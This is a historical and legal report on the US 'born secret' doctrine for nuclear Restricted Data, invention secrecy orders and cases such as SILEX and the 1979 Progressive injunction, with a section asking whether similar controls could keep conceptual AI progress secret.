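# "Born secret" knowledge: law, history and the control of ideas in AI

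## What "born secret" means

"Born secret", or "born classified", describes knowledge that the law treats as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. The doctrine is American and covers only nuclear weapons, the production of the materials that fuel them, and the use of those materials to produce energy. It comes from the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954. Under the Act, this knowledge is "Restricted Data" and stays secret until the government declassifies it.

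Richard Hewlett, chief historian of the Department of Energy, described the doctrine in a study appended to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). He wrote that the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme until 1975, had always maintained that certain information was born classified, even if it arose "in the mind of a private citizen working in his own home". The Commission and its staff almost never used the phrase themselves.

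Every government keeps secrets about its own work, but it is much stranger for a government to claim secrecy over what a private person works out alone. The easiest way to see why is to look at how the United States makes its other secrets.

### Ordinary classification

Outside the nuclear field, information becomes secret in the United States when an official decides to classify it. The President, not Congress, sets most of the rules for that decision. Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, September 2026) describes a system that runs almost exclusively on executive orders, with nuclear weapons information as the most notable exception.

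The current order is Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009. Its text, on the White House's *21st Century Government* page, sets four conditions, and information must meet all of them:

1. An official who holds the authority to classify makes the decision.
2. The government owns the information, produced it or had it produced, or controls it.
3. The information belongs to one of eight categories. These include weapons systems, cryptology, and scientific or technological matters that relate to national security.
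4. The official determines that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads, and officials they have authorized can make this decision. A government employee without that authority who finds something dangerous must protect it and send it to the right agency, which then has 30 days to decide. A new finding is therefore not classified automatically, even inside the government. Under the order, information stays unclassified if an official has significant doubt about the need for secrecy, and basic scientific research not clearly related to national security cannot be classified. An official who does classify information must also set a date or event for its release, ordinarily no more than 25 years away.

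The most important condition here is government ownership or control. The order defines "information" as only knowledge that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. This excludes what a private person knows independently of the government, however dangerous it may be. President Carter's 1978 order was more explicit. In a clause quoted by the House Committee on Government Operations, it barred officials from classifying private research that drew on no classified source unless the government first acquired a proprietary interest in the product. The clause did not affect the Invention Secrecy Act, under which the government can forbid an inventor to disclose the contents of a patent application.

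### Secrecy by subject

The committee explains that an executive order describes information that officials should classify, while the Atomic Energy Act defines a subject and makes all data on it Restricted Data, whatever the source. Executive Order 13526 does not change this and leaves the handling and release of Restricted Data to the Act.

Arvin Quist's history of the American system, *Security Classification of Information* (2002), describes two features of Restricted Data as unique. Information that fits the definition is in the category from its origin, without anyone having to put it there, and the government need not own or control it. On Quist's reading, officials have no power to make something Restricted Data. They can only find that it fits the definition, or release it. Nuclear information is therefore secret by default, unlike ordinary information, which is open unless an official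 classifies it.

The argument for such a blunt rule is that a nuclear discovery might matter so much to national security that control could not wait for an official to notice it. Government lawyers made this case in 1979, when they sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. They told the court that Congress had wanted to prevent disclosure before the United States could assess what the information was worth. They added that the author's original work could also be Restricted Data.

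### One notebook under both rules

Suppose a physics student with no security clearance, working at home from published textbooks and papers, derives a result that would help someone design a nuclear weapon. She has never seen a government document, and the government doesn't fund her work.

Under Executive Order 13526 she is free to publish. An official who read her notebook might easily conclude that disclosure would damage national security, and weapons are on the order's list of categories. He still could not classify the result, because the government does not own it, did not commission it and does not control it. That could change if she had a research contract with the Department of Defense or sold her rights to the government.

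Under the Atomic Energy Act, the same notebook contains Restricted Data as soon as she has the result, although no official has seen it and she may not suspect it herself. She has broken no law by deriving it, but Quist explains that the Act forbids communicating Restricted Data to people without authorisation, including her supervisor, her flatmate and the editors of most physics journals. She has no authorisation either, and Quist points out that a person could originate Restricted Data and then not be allowed to possess it, for lack of a clearance.

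Her reliance on published physics may not protect her. The House committee reviewed court decisions on when information is in the public domain and concluded that information is not necessarily public just because its parts are. Her state of mind would matter more in a criminal case, where a prosecutor would have to show that she intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or had reason to believe the data would be used in that way.

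The claim that no official needs to act must be qualified for privately generated information. Department of Energy regulations in the eCFR, the government's online version of the Code of Federal Regulations, require the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to determine in writing whether such information is Restricted Data, and neither can delegate the task. CustomsMobile's *Can information generated by private entities*, a copy of a companion provision checked in May 2025, adds that the department must then announce the determination in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, but need not reveal any details.

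It is not entirely clear how this rule fits with the Act. If the Act makes information secret at birth, the Secretary's signature only recognises a status that the notebook already had. Yet under the regulation the department "may classify" private information, which suggests that the signature creates the status. The difference matters to the student before anyone signs. If the Act creates the status, she already holds Restricted Data, and emailing a friend about it could be an offence. If the signature creates it, she has some freedom to share her work, at least until a letter arrives. The rule makes it less likely that a junior official will claim her work without anyone senior noticing, but it gives her no way to know in advance whether her work is classified.

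### Three situations under one phrase

Strictly, information is born secret only when a statute makes it so. The statute covers a subject and binds everyone within its reach, including people who never agreed to anything. People also use the phrase more loosely for two other cases, and the differences affect what we can learn from each.

Outsiders sometimes repeat a discovery made inside a secret agency. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets two parties communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Academics in the United States found and published the same principles a few years later. The British work was secret from the day of its discovery, but that secrecy was a condition of working for the agency, so it did not bind the Americans.

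The other is voluntary withholding, in which discoverers decide, alone or by agreement, not to publish. Physicists who studied nuclear fission did this before the United States entered the Second World War. Quist stresses that they acted without government urging. No statute required them to withhold their work, so the arrangement depended on persuading each person who had something to publish.

Success at keeping an idea secret in one situation is weak evidence about another. Even if a dozen physicists who know each other can hold back a paper, Congress may not be able to silence a stranger. Similarly, an idea that an agency's vetted staff kept secret for years might not stay secret in a university department.

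### What any such secrecy has to do

For all their differences, these arrangements face the same four tasks.

1. **Define its subject.** People have to be able to tell what is secret and what is not. The Atomic Energy Act does this with a broad description of nuclear data, an agency can do it by treating whatever a project produces as secret, and a group of scientists has to rely on judgement. If the boundary is wide, harmless work falls inside it. If it is narrow, the discovery that matters may fall outside, particularly when nobody has foreseen it.
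2. **Learn of discoveries.** An agency employs its discoverers and can read their reports. A statute that covers private citizens comes with no such window. Representative Paul McCloskey raised this at the House committee's hearings in 1980. The Department of Energy held, and he agreed, that it could not review private citizens' work in advance and still do its basic job. In that case, he said, the government might have no remedy.
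3. **Restrain the discoverer.** The means range from a colleague's request to conditions of employment and criminal penalties. The most direct is prior restraint, a government or court order that forbids publication before it happens. American courts start from a strong presumption against it because the First Amendment protects speech and the press.
4. **Outlast leaks and rediscovery.** A leak is any passage of the secret from those who hold it to others, whether by theft, talk, a change of job or accident. Rediscovery is a second party's reaching the same result without access to the first party's work. Punishment can deter some leaks. It does nothing about a physicist in another country who owns the same textbooks. And recovery is close to impossible: the press lawyer Floyd Abrams told the committee that nobody can effectively put public material back in the bottle.

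The tasks depend on one another. A clear definition is of little use if no official hears about the discovery it covers, and a court order against one author comes too late if another has already published the same information. Secrecy can also be useful when it is temporary. If a government wants a two-year lead over a rival, whether it gets one depends mostly on how soon someone else has the same idea.

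### Ideas, weights and chips

Anyone who wanted to keep progress in artificial intelligence confidential would also face these tasks, and would first have to decide what kind of progress to hide. Conceptual AI progress means new ideas about how to build or train AI systems, which researchers also call algorithmic insights. It does not include the trained systems themselves, the data, or the computer chips used to train and run them.

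Dropout, a training method published in 2012, is a good example because it is so short. It applies to neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of their connections. Large networks tend to memorise their examples and then do badly on new ones. Dropout switches off a random share of the units, often half, at each training step, so that no unit can come to depend on particular others. After training, all the units stay on, and a simple rescaling compensates. A competent programmer needs little more than that description and a few lines of code to use the method.

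A model's weights, by contrast, are the numbers that make up the trained system, stored in a file that can be hundreds of gigabytes or larger. A company can keep the file on a few machines, encrypt it and log who opens it. Thieves may still get it, but only by copying it. A rival is very unlikely to rediscover the weights, because training a separate model will produce different numbers, even if the two systems are equally capable. The rival's success might make the original weights less valuable without revealing any of them.

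Chips are easier still to track. They are physical goods, so each can be in only one place at a time, and the most advanced ones come from a small number of factories. Officials can count them, license their sale and stop them at a border.

An idea like dropout can't be controlled in any of these ways. An engineer who changes employers can hand back the laptop and every document and still know the method. No log records who has understood it. Two groups that start from the same published research may reach it within months of each other without either taking anything from the other. Controlling chips can still limit what people do with an idea, since many training methods are useful only at great expense, but it does not keep the idea secret.

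Ordinary classification would not help much here either. A researcher at a private AI company who thinks of a better training method is in the same position as the student under Executive Order 13526. No official has the power to classify the idea, whatever damage its publication might do, unless the work is for the government or the government has acquired control of it.

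## How the Atomic Energy Act makes knowledge secret at creation

The Atomic Energy Act makes private ideas secret from birth through the way Congress defined Restricted Data, and especially through what it left out of the definition. The Act has no clause that states this rule explicitly.

### The definition

Under the 1954 Act, which is still in force, Restricted Data means "all data concerning" any of three subjects:

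1. the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
2. the production of special nuclear material, which is mainly plutonium and enriched uranium;
3. the use of that material to produce energy.

The only exception is for data that the government has declassified or otherwise removed from the category. Congress did not limit the category by who produced the data, where, or with whose money, and it did not require that the data be dangerous. A trivial measurement and a working bomb design both qualify if they concern one of the covered subjects. The government considers harm only when someone proposes to release them.

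A new result on one of these subjects is Restricted Data from the moment someone discovers it. Information leaves that category only when officials release it, and they cannot have released a result they do not know exists.

*Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a chapter of Quist's history, points out that Congress never called Restricted Data "classified". Congress only provided for declassifying it, which implies that it is already classified.

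### From wartime rule to statute

The definition preserved the practice of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The House Committee on Government Operations recounts that everything about the project, including its existence, was secret during the war, and that barely 20 officials had formal access to information from all its parts. Staff had to accept this secrecy as a condition of the work and assign to the government their rights to any invention in the field.

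Senator Brien McMahon's first bill for peacetime control, introduced in December 1945, was far more liberal. It separated basic scientific data from "related technical information". Scientists could share their results freely, but the government could restrict the techniques used to get them, within the meaning of the Espionage Act. As news broke of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada, McMahon's committee abandoned the distinction. In April 1946 it renamed the section on "Dissemination of Information" as "Control of Information" and created the category of Restricted Data.

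The distinction would have been hard to apply anyway. How readily carbon absorbs neutrons is a fact of nature, but engineers also use it to judge whether graphite will work in a reactor.

The committee did not expect secrecy to last. In its report, it described the American secrets as largely "secrets of nature", which other nations could and would discover, and warned that the protection they gave was weakening daily. Congress still chose tight control, and President Truman signed the Act on 1 August 1946.

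Wartime secrecy had covered people inside one project. The new definition kept the rule that everything was secret until released, but did not mention the project. Congress wrote "all data" rather than "all data that the Commission holds", so the definition could apply to anyone.

### What changed in 1954

By 1953 companies wanted to develop power reactors, but much of what they needed to know was Restricted Data. Congress responded with a new statute that let private firms see secret data in specified fields if they accepted the Atomic Energy Commission's security rules, allowed more sharing with other countries, and eased the test for release. The definition of Restricted Data changed only slightly. Congress added the "design" of weapons to their manufacture and use, and replaced "fissionable material" with "special nuclear material" and "power" with "energy".

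Mary Cheh, a law professor whose 1980 article the House committee reprinted, traced earlier drafts of the bill that would have changed much more. The first would have released Restricted Data automatically after three years unless the Commission specifically found that it should stay secret. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which drafted the bill, then replaced this with a clause that would have ended secrecy at birth by requiring the Commission to classify information before it became Restricted Data.

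J. Lee Rankin, an Assistant Attorney General, objected. He testified that prosecutors in espionage trials would have to prove that the Commission had classified the information properly, and might have to put in evidence its classification guides, some of which were secret. This apparently persuaded the Joint Committee, which returned to the 1946 approach. If so, the born-secret rule survived in 1954 mostly because it made spies easier to prosecute, a reason that has little to do with private discoverers.

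### What the Act forbids, and to whom

The main offence applies to anyone who has Restricted Data, "lawfully or unlawfully", and communicates, transmits or discloses it to anyone else. It makes no difference how the person came by the data, so working it out alone is enough. A conviction still depends on the person's state of mind, which also sets the penalty:

- **Intent** to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to a foreign nation. The maximum penalty in 1954 was death. By 1980 it was life imprisonment.
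- **Reason to believe** that someone will use the data in either of those ways. In 1980 this carried up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both.

Companion sections cover people who acquire Restricted Data, or alter it, with the first of these intentions.

The rule is stricter for people with authorised access, such as government employees and contractors. They commit an offence if they knowingly pass Restricted Data to someone without authorisation, even if they intend no harm. The penalty is much lighter, though. In 1954 it was a fine of $2,500.

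The government therefore cannot punish every disclosure of secret information. If the student with the notebook explained her result to her flatmate, a prosecutor would struggle to show that she had reason to expect injury to the United States. Posting it online would be riskier for her, because people in a foreign weapons programme could read it.

Punishment also comes too late to keep anything secret. The Act therefore allows the Attorney General to ask a court for an injunction, an order that forbids an act, when the Commission judges that someone is about to violate the Act or a rule made under it. This power covers every kind of violation, with no special terms for speech. It is unclear whether Congress meant "communicates" to include publishing. Harold Edgar and Benno Schmidt, whose 1973 law review article the House committee cites, found nothing on the point in the legislative history.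 The government first used the power against a publisher in the *Progressive* case of 1979.

The Act has one way of alerting officials to discoveries. As passed in 1954, it required anyone who made an invention or discovery useful in atomic energy to report it to the Commission or file a patent application within 90 days. The Commissioner of Patents had to keep the Commission informed of such applications. Officials should therefore learn of a discovery if the inventor wants a patent, but they are much less likely to learn of a result that a physicist sees as material for a paper.

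### How information leaves the category

Officials had to release some nuclear information before any statute governed its release. In August 1945 the Army published the Smyth Report, a general account of how the project had made the bomb. Quist's *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information* reproduces the rules for choosing the report's contents. One test was whether 15 competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover the information within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. In effect, officials were estimating how long rediscovery would take and treating anything under a year as hardly worth hiding.

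Congress set a harder test in 1946. The Commission could release only data that it could publish without "adversely affecting the common defense and security". The Commission's second Director of Classification found this test difficult to meet, because almost any technical fact might be of some help to an adversary.

Section 142 of the 1954 Act replaced this with "undue risk". An official can now accept some risk if there is a good enough reason to publish. The section also requires a continuous review of what can be released, a task that has since passed to the Department of Energy.

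Information can also leave the category and stay secret. If the Department of Defense agrees, data that mainly concern the military use of weapons can move to a misleadingly named class, Formerly Restricted Data, which military personnel can see with an ordinary clearance. Intelligence about other countries' nuclear programmes can move out in a similar way and then falls under the rules for ordinary classified information.

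The Department of Energy first codified its procedures in 1998, in Part 1045 of its regulations. Part 1045 required the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to decide personally on privately generated information. It also barred the Director of Declassification from classifying information if there was significant doubt about the need. Quist thinks this second rule misreads the law, since officials have no power to make anything Restricted Data. He also doubts that the Act allows them to settle unclear cases in favour of openness. The rule looks like an attempt to run Restricted Data more like ordinary classification, in which officials decide what becomes secret, even though the Act makes Restricted Data secret at creation.

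### Could scientists tell what they might publish?

James R. Newman, who had been counsel to McMahon's committee, objected in a 1947 law review article that scientists could not tell what they were allowed to publish. The difficulty arises because the Act's definition makes everything on the listed subjects secret except what the government has released. A physicist therefore cannot tell whether a paper is secret without knowing what has been released.

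The Army had already started to write down what should stay secret. In November 1945 a committee of seven scientists under Richard Tolman, an adviser to the head of the Manhattan Project, sorted the project's topics into those for immediate release, those for possible release and those to hold back. Its work became the first declassification guide in March 1946. The guide was itself secret. The scientists had advised against distributing all of it because the complete list would give an overall picture of the project, and each reviewer received only the part he needed. At first, the Army also kept secret anything the guide did not specifically list as unclassified.

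Declassification was slow. According to Quist, reviewers had declassified about 500 documents by the end of 1946, out of the hundreds of thousands that the wartime project had produced. In 1947 they examined about 1,200 more and recommended releasing over 1,000 of them. Such a high approval rate suggests that a lot of harmless science was still secret only because no one had reviewed it, although the reviewers may have started with the easy documents.

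In August 1948 the Commission went further and lifted its restrictions on mathematics, instruments, and physical and biological research, except where the work involved fission, weapons or the properties of elements above atomic number 90, which include uranium and plutonium. Laboratory directors could also release reports in certain fields without sending them to the Commission first. Mathematicians and biologists now had a fairly clear answer to Newman's objection, but university reactor physicists still lacked one and had no right to see the guides that might have provided it.

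In 1954, Jerome Luntz, editor of the trade magazine *Nucleonics*, asked the Joint Committee what would happen to him if he printed an unsolicited article from abroad on a subject the Commission had told him was classified, such as the fabrication of reactor fuel elements. He had no clearance, so nobody could legally tell him which facts were secret.

It is hard to see how any guide could solve this. In *How nuclear information has been hidden*, a review of the historian Alex Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data*, Harris (2021) notes that knowledge of what is useful for weapons was itself restricted. A guide precise enough to show Luntz which information was restricted would also have shown a foreign weapons designer what to look for.

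The 1998 regulations helped by naming 14 areas in which the department would presume that information was unclassified and six in which it would presume that information was classified. However, they also allowed officials to classify new information in a subject the department had already declassified, provided the information was not yet widely disseminated. This removes much of the reassurance for a discoverer, since a new result has had no time to spread. Quist observes that, under earlier interpretations of the Act, the government could not reclassify Restricted Data after declassifying it.

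### Did Congress mean to cover private discoverers?

Congress did not specify whether the definition covers private discoverers. In 1947 Attorney General Tom Clark wrote to the Commission that there was "considerable indication" that Congress meant to cover all atomic development, whether or not the government sponsored it. He admitted that applying the Act to private work would be difficult, and suggested that Congress could remove the doubt by adding a phrase such as "whatever the source or origin". The Commission forwarded his letter to the Joint Committee, but Congress did not adopt the suggestion.

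The question stayed theoretical through the 1950s, while the Commission kept all Restricted Data under contracts and access permits. It became practical in the 1960s, when the Commission drafted rules for private research and asserted that the definition covered information from people who had never worked on a government programme.

Wayne Barrett, a lawyer at the Department of Justice, accepted that one could read the definition that way in isolation. But he considered control over private ideas a drastic step, and he would have expected Congress to mention it in the opening sections, where it explained the reasons for its other domestic controls. He also argued that the Act's specific power to make rules protecting Restricted Data covered only data that people received through an activity authorised under the Act. Franklin Parks, for the Commission, conceded that these arguments had "substantial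 merit", but replied that in 1946 Congress had cared above all about protecting the secret of the bomb, and that lawyers should read each section in that light. The House committee records that Justice officials eventually accepted the draft rules on condition that the Commission remove the references to criminal penalties. By 1979, in the *Progressive* case, the government's lawyers were presenting Congress's intention to cover private work as settled.

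Wellerstein is more cautious. In a passage that Harris quotes, he writes that the 1946 statute "was open to the interpretation" that nuclear weapons information is born secret, whoever it comes from. The wording allowed that reading, but this does not show that Congress planned it. Cheh's search of the record also suggests that Congress may not have. In the committee reports and floor debates, members treated Restricted Data as something that the government owned or controlled. She argued that the duty to report inventions, together with the limits on nuclear patents, may have been their answer to important private discoveries, in which case they did not need a definition that covered everyone. She concluded that if Congress did intend to control private information, it had done so in a highly ambiguous way.

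The hearings were less one-sided than the debates. In 1946 Secretary of War Robert Patterson told McMahon's committee that the Espionage Act did not prohibit people from communicating militarily valuable information that private persons had discovered or developed. So the drafters had at least heard of the gap, although Patterson mentioned it alongside other weaknesses and nobody seems to have taken it up in debate. In 1954 Representative Carl Durham raised a case almost identical to that of the student with her notebook. A physicist who had never dealt with the Commission or seen a classified document might write a newspaper article that still counted as classified, and Durham said this worried him. E. Blythe Stason, a law school dean, asked in writing whether Restricted Data included data that nobody had yet reported to the Commission, and got no answer.

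By 1954, at least one member of the committee drafting the law could see that it might cover an outsider's ideas, and the committee left the wording unchanged. The view that nobody foresaw the problem is therefore more accurate for 1946 than for 1954.

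## How the government has claimed private discoveries

In the 1960s, while government lawyers argued over whether the Atomic Energy Act covered private research, several American companies were working in a secret field. Officials have since claimed private nuclear work only a few times, nearly always without going to court. They have used a second law, the Invention Secrecy Act, which applies to patents, far more often.

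### Gas centrifuges

The companies were developing the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium. The same machines can produce both the slightly enriched uranium that most power reactors need and the highly enriched uranium that bombs need.

Officials knew about this research from the start. Quist records that four companies held Atomic Energy Commission permits for access to Restricted Data. In the mid-to-late 1960s the Commission asked them to stop the research, and they did. A request was probably enough because refusing would have put a company's permit at risk. The permits also make this a poor test of the born-secret rule, since the firms were not working independently of the government.

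The technology spread anyway. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuges together. Later in the decade, A. Q. Khan, who had worked for a Dutch contractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan. Neither case depended on a leak from the American companies.

### Laser fusion at KMS

KMS Fusion, a Michigan company, wanted to generate power by using lasers to compress small pellets of fusion fuel. The idea came from Keith Brueckner, a physicist who had worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. According to Scienceline, the Commission asked him to attend a Soviet fusion conference in 1968, and he came back excited. He pursued the idea with KMS from 1969.

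The Commission took an interest because the physics overlaps with that of the hydrogen bomb. Bryan Siebert, a former director of the Department of Energy's Office of Classification, recalled that in the early 1970s officials considered some of the company's technology classified. He also told the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows government secrecy, that a widely read account of the case was "inaccurate in many ways", so the account's finer details may be unreliable.

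The Commission already knew Brueckner. It had sent him to the conference, and his years at Los Alamos gave it grounds to suspect that his ideas drew on secret work. KMS was allowed to continue, and in 1974 it reported the first fusion reactions produced by compressing a pellet with lasers. It later worked under government contracts. Physicists at the government's Livermore laboratory had published the basic idea in 1972, so it was no longer secret by then.

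### A student's bomb design

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, used public information to design an atomic bomb on paper. His case is the closest real one to that of the student with the notebook, although nobody built the bomb to test the design.

He did not try to hide the paper from the government. He wanted to show that plutonium needed stronger safeguards, and his argument depended on his being an unremarkable student: "if I could design a bomb, almost any intelligent person could". Newspapers soon reported the story, so officials could learn of the design without an application from him.

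Zhang and Henderson write in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the government classified the paper and made it illegal to distribute. This claim is common, but their post cites no order, letter or ruling to support it. Even if the born-secret rule made the design Restricted Data from the start, that would not show that any official examined the paper and asserted control.

There is weak evidence that none did. When Siebert and Andrew Weston-Dawkes, then director of the Office of Classification, recalled cases of classified private information for the Federation of American Scientists, neither is reported to have mentioned Phillips. They may have left him out because they were thinking of new inventions, and the government had known how to design a bomb since 1945. The claim is best treated as unproven.

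Suppressing the paper would have achieved little in any case, since Phillips had used public sources.

### SILEX

SILEX is a method of enriching uranium with lasers. Silex Systems, an Australian company, began developing it in 1992. In 1996, the American company USEC bought the rights to evaluate and further develop the process, according to a Department of Energy notice (2001).

In 1996, USEC was still a government-owned corporation and ran the country's enrichment plants, so the American government could easily learn about SILEX. The American and Australian governments signed an agreement on the technology in 1999. The agreement mattered because an American statute gave Washington little practical control over scientists working in Australia.

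In June 2001 the department announced that the Secretary of Energy had classified privately generated information about "certain elements of the SILEX process" as Restricted Data. Quist calls this the first use of the 1998 regulation on private information and dates it to 26 June. That is probably when the notice appeared in the Federal Register, since the notice is dated 19 June and describes the decision as already made.

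An official told Secrecy News (2001), the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, that the process had been "non-adversarial" and that the owners would not contest the result. They had little reason to contest it, because anyone who wants to build an enrichment plant in the United States needs a federal licence, and secrecy also keeps a valuable method from competitors.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the secret has held. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* reported that a 2007 Los Alamos paper described the method in new detail, but that paper may not have revealed what the department had classified. In 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed General Electric-Hitachi to build a SILEX plant in North Carolina. The Federation of American Scientists was among the groups that opposed the process because it might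 help nuclear weapons spread. The company never built the plant, but other governments could infer from the licence that the method was worth trying.

### How rare are these cases?

The Federation of American Scientists once described SILEX as the only private discovery the government had ever classified under the Act, then published a correction. Weston-Dawkes could recall, offhand, at least one other case, involving "an AVLIS-like technology" (AVLIS is another way of enriching uranium with lasers). Siebert added the case of KMS.

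That makes three cases since 1946, two of them known from officials' memories. There may be others that neither man remembered. The total also depends on whether to count the centrifuge companies, which stopped work on request rather than because of an official ruling that their results were secret. The Federation leaves out disputes with writers such as Howard Morland, the author of the *Progressive* article, because they concerned information that the government already possessed and had classified.

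The government has rarely used this power against new private inventions, even counting borderline cases. It has claimed many more through the patent system.

### Secrecy orders on patents

To get a patent, an inventor must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it, so patents are a convenient source of information for foreign governments. The United States issued its first secrecy orders during the First World War and used them again in the Second. Lily Nestor explains in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (2026) that Congress passed the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 when a peace treaty with Japan was about to end the wartime orders and release the inventions they covered.

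The Act works differently from the born-secret rule. It can apply to an invention in any field, including an AI method, but the invention is not secret under the Act until the government issues an order. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Screening.** Patent Office staff check applications against a list of sensitive subjects. The current list is itself classified. The 1971 version included chemical warfare agents, but also solar generators and inflatable boats.
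2. **An agency's opinion.** The office refers a sensitive application to the relevant agency, such as the Navy or the Department of Energy, which judges whether disclosure would harm national security.
3. **The order.** If the agency decides that it would, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order. The inventor may not disclose the invention, and the office will neither publish the application nor grant a patent.
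4. **Renewal.** An order lasts for one year. The agency can renew it for up to a year at a time, with no limit on the number of renewals, by giving notice that the national interest still requires it.
5. **Compensation.** Once the office finds that the application would otherwise qualify for a patent, the inventor can claim compensation from the agency that asked for the order, and can sue if they do not agree on a sum.

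An inventor who breaks an order risks up to two years in prison, a fine and the loss of any right to a patent. The inventor can instead petition the Patent Office to lift or change the order, but the office forwards such petitions to the appropriate defence agency for a decision. It expects about five petitions a year to lift an order (USPTO, 2025), although thousands of orders are in force. An inventor who loses can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, but Nestor considers success unlikely because the inventor may not know why the agency objected.

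Compensation is also difficult to get. The inventor has to prove a loss but cannot show the invention to potential customers. Nestor quotes the House Committee on Government Operations, which found that the right to compensation "appears more illusory than real". Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, a married couple who had invented a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles, were a rare exception. The government placed their work under secrecy orders from 2009, and they sued in 2014. The government eventually lifted the orders and paid them $63,000. Because they settled, no court ruled on their claim that the orders violated the Constitution.

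### How many inventions are under secrecy orders?

The latest official figures cover the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, when 6,471 orders were in force. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* collects the Patent Office's numbers:

| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New orders | Orders lifted | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
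| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

The last column counts what the office calls "John Doe" orders. These apply to inventors who are neither government employees nor contractors, so the inventions were made without government money. There were 76 new John Doe orders in five years, about 11% of all new orders. The table does not give the number of older ones still in force.

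Most orders therefore cover work in which the government already had a stake. The steep rise in 2024 came almost entirely from the Navy, the Air Force and the Pentagon's office for technology security, and no new orders were placed on private inventors that year. The practice probably continued, though, because *Your patent sucks*, a video transcript and an unofficial source, gives 18 new orders on private inventors in fiscal 2025, with 6,543 orders of all kinds in force.

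A secrecy order can last longer than the invention's commercial value. When the Federation of American Scientists (2018) asked the Patent Office whether any invention released from secrecy that year had later received a patent, the office had no record of one.

Secrecy orders can also come too late, because American law lets an inventor publish an invention and apply for a patent up to a year later. An agency may then be able to stop the inventor from disclosing more, but foreign governments can keep copies of what was published. Nestor argues that a reform which took effect in 2013 weakened the Invention Secrecy Act by widening this allowance, particularly for disclosures abroad.

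### How officials find out

In most of these cases, officials learned of a discovery because the discoverer wanted something from the government. The centrifuge companies needed permits, inventors wanted patents, and SILEX reached the United States through a government-owned company. KMS fits this pattern less closely, since Brueckner already had ties to the Commission. These relationships also gave officials leverage, because they could withhold a permit, licence or patent, and they seldom had to ask a judge to enforce the secrecy.

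Phillips was an exception, because he sought publicity and did not ask for permission. Officials have also searched for discoveries themselves. Weston-Dawkes told the Federation of American Scientists that there was "a long history" of the department approaching people in the private sector whose work needed review. In 1972 the Commission published a notice instructing "any person" working on isotope separation, which includes uranium enrichment, to report whenever a process had been shown to work. The Commission would then advise them on classification. The notice applied to more than permit holders and patent applicants, but it relied on researchers to read it and come forward.

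The pattern may also be partly a selection effect. Officials can only claim discoveries they hear about, so a list of their claims will include many people who applied for something. A physicist who put a sensitive result in a drawer, or published it in a journal that no official read, would not appear on the list. Nobody knows how many such people there have been. The cases are therefore better evidence of how officials deal with discoveries they know about than of how many they miss.

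## Stopping a publisher: the Progressive case of 1979

The born-secret rule has had one real test in court. In March 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, to stop it from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had never had access to secret weapons documents. A judge blocked the article for six months, and the government then dropped the case before an appeals court could rule.

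Unlike the student with the notebook, Morland was rediscovering something the government already knew and had classified, since the United States had first exploded a hydrogen bomb in the early 1950s. This made the government's case easier, because it could claim to be protecting an existing secret and not just an idea that fell within the Atomic Energy Act.

### How Morland worked it out

Morland was a former air force pilot who had taken a few undergraduate science courses. He wanted the United States to give up nuclear weapons and thought showing people how a bomb was put together would make it more real to them. He also hoped to provoke a test of the Act. The magazine's managing editor, Sam Day, commissioned him in 1978.

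In a talk to a law school symposium, Morland described a lot of trial and error. He began with two encyclopedia articles on the hydrogen bomb, but their drawings did not match, and neither drawing made complete sense to him. With a travel allowance of $500, he took the unclassified tours of six of the seven factories that made the bomb's components. He also interviewed five well-known experts, but he says that none of them both knew the secret and was helpful.

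Morland would sketch a design, show it to someone who might know better, and try again. George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told him that one sketch would not work. In November 1978, Morland showed one of the encyclopedia drawings to a Manhattan Project veteran at Los Alamos and asked him to add some detail. The man mentioned something that the drawing lacked, and Morland saw how the two drawings might fit together.

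Saying that he worked only from open sources is therefore slightly generous. Most of his material was public and he did the synthesis himself, but he also had a hint from someone who seems to have had inside knowledge. In this report's terms, his article was mostly rediscovery but also involved a small leak.

### How the government found out

Day sent drafts to several reviewers. According to *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981), one reviewer, a graduate student, gave his copy to Rathjens. For years Rathjens had challenged his students to work out the secret, and none had succeeded. Rathjens phoned the magazine to argue against publication. When the editors disagreed, he sent the draft to the Department of Energy and told the magazine he had done so.

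The editors then sent the department the final version on 27 February 1979 and asked it to check the article's accuracy. Like the inventors who applied for patents, they wanted something from the government, although Rathjens had already alerted it to the article.

Officials first phoned the magazine on 1 March and visited the next day, offering to help rewrite the secret passages so that the rest of the article could be published. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer replied that the magazine would publish unless the government promptly got a court order. The government sued the following day. The only federal judge in the district withdrew, so the case went to Robert Warren in Milwaukee, who issued a temporary restraining order on 9 March.

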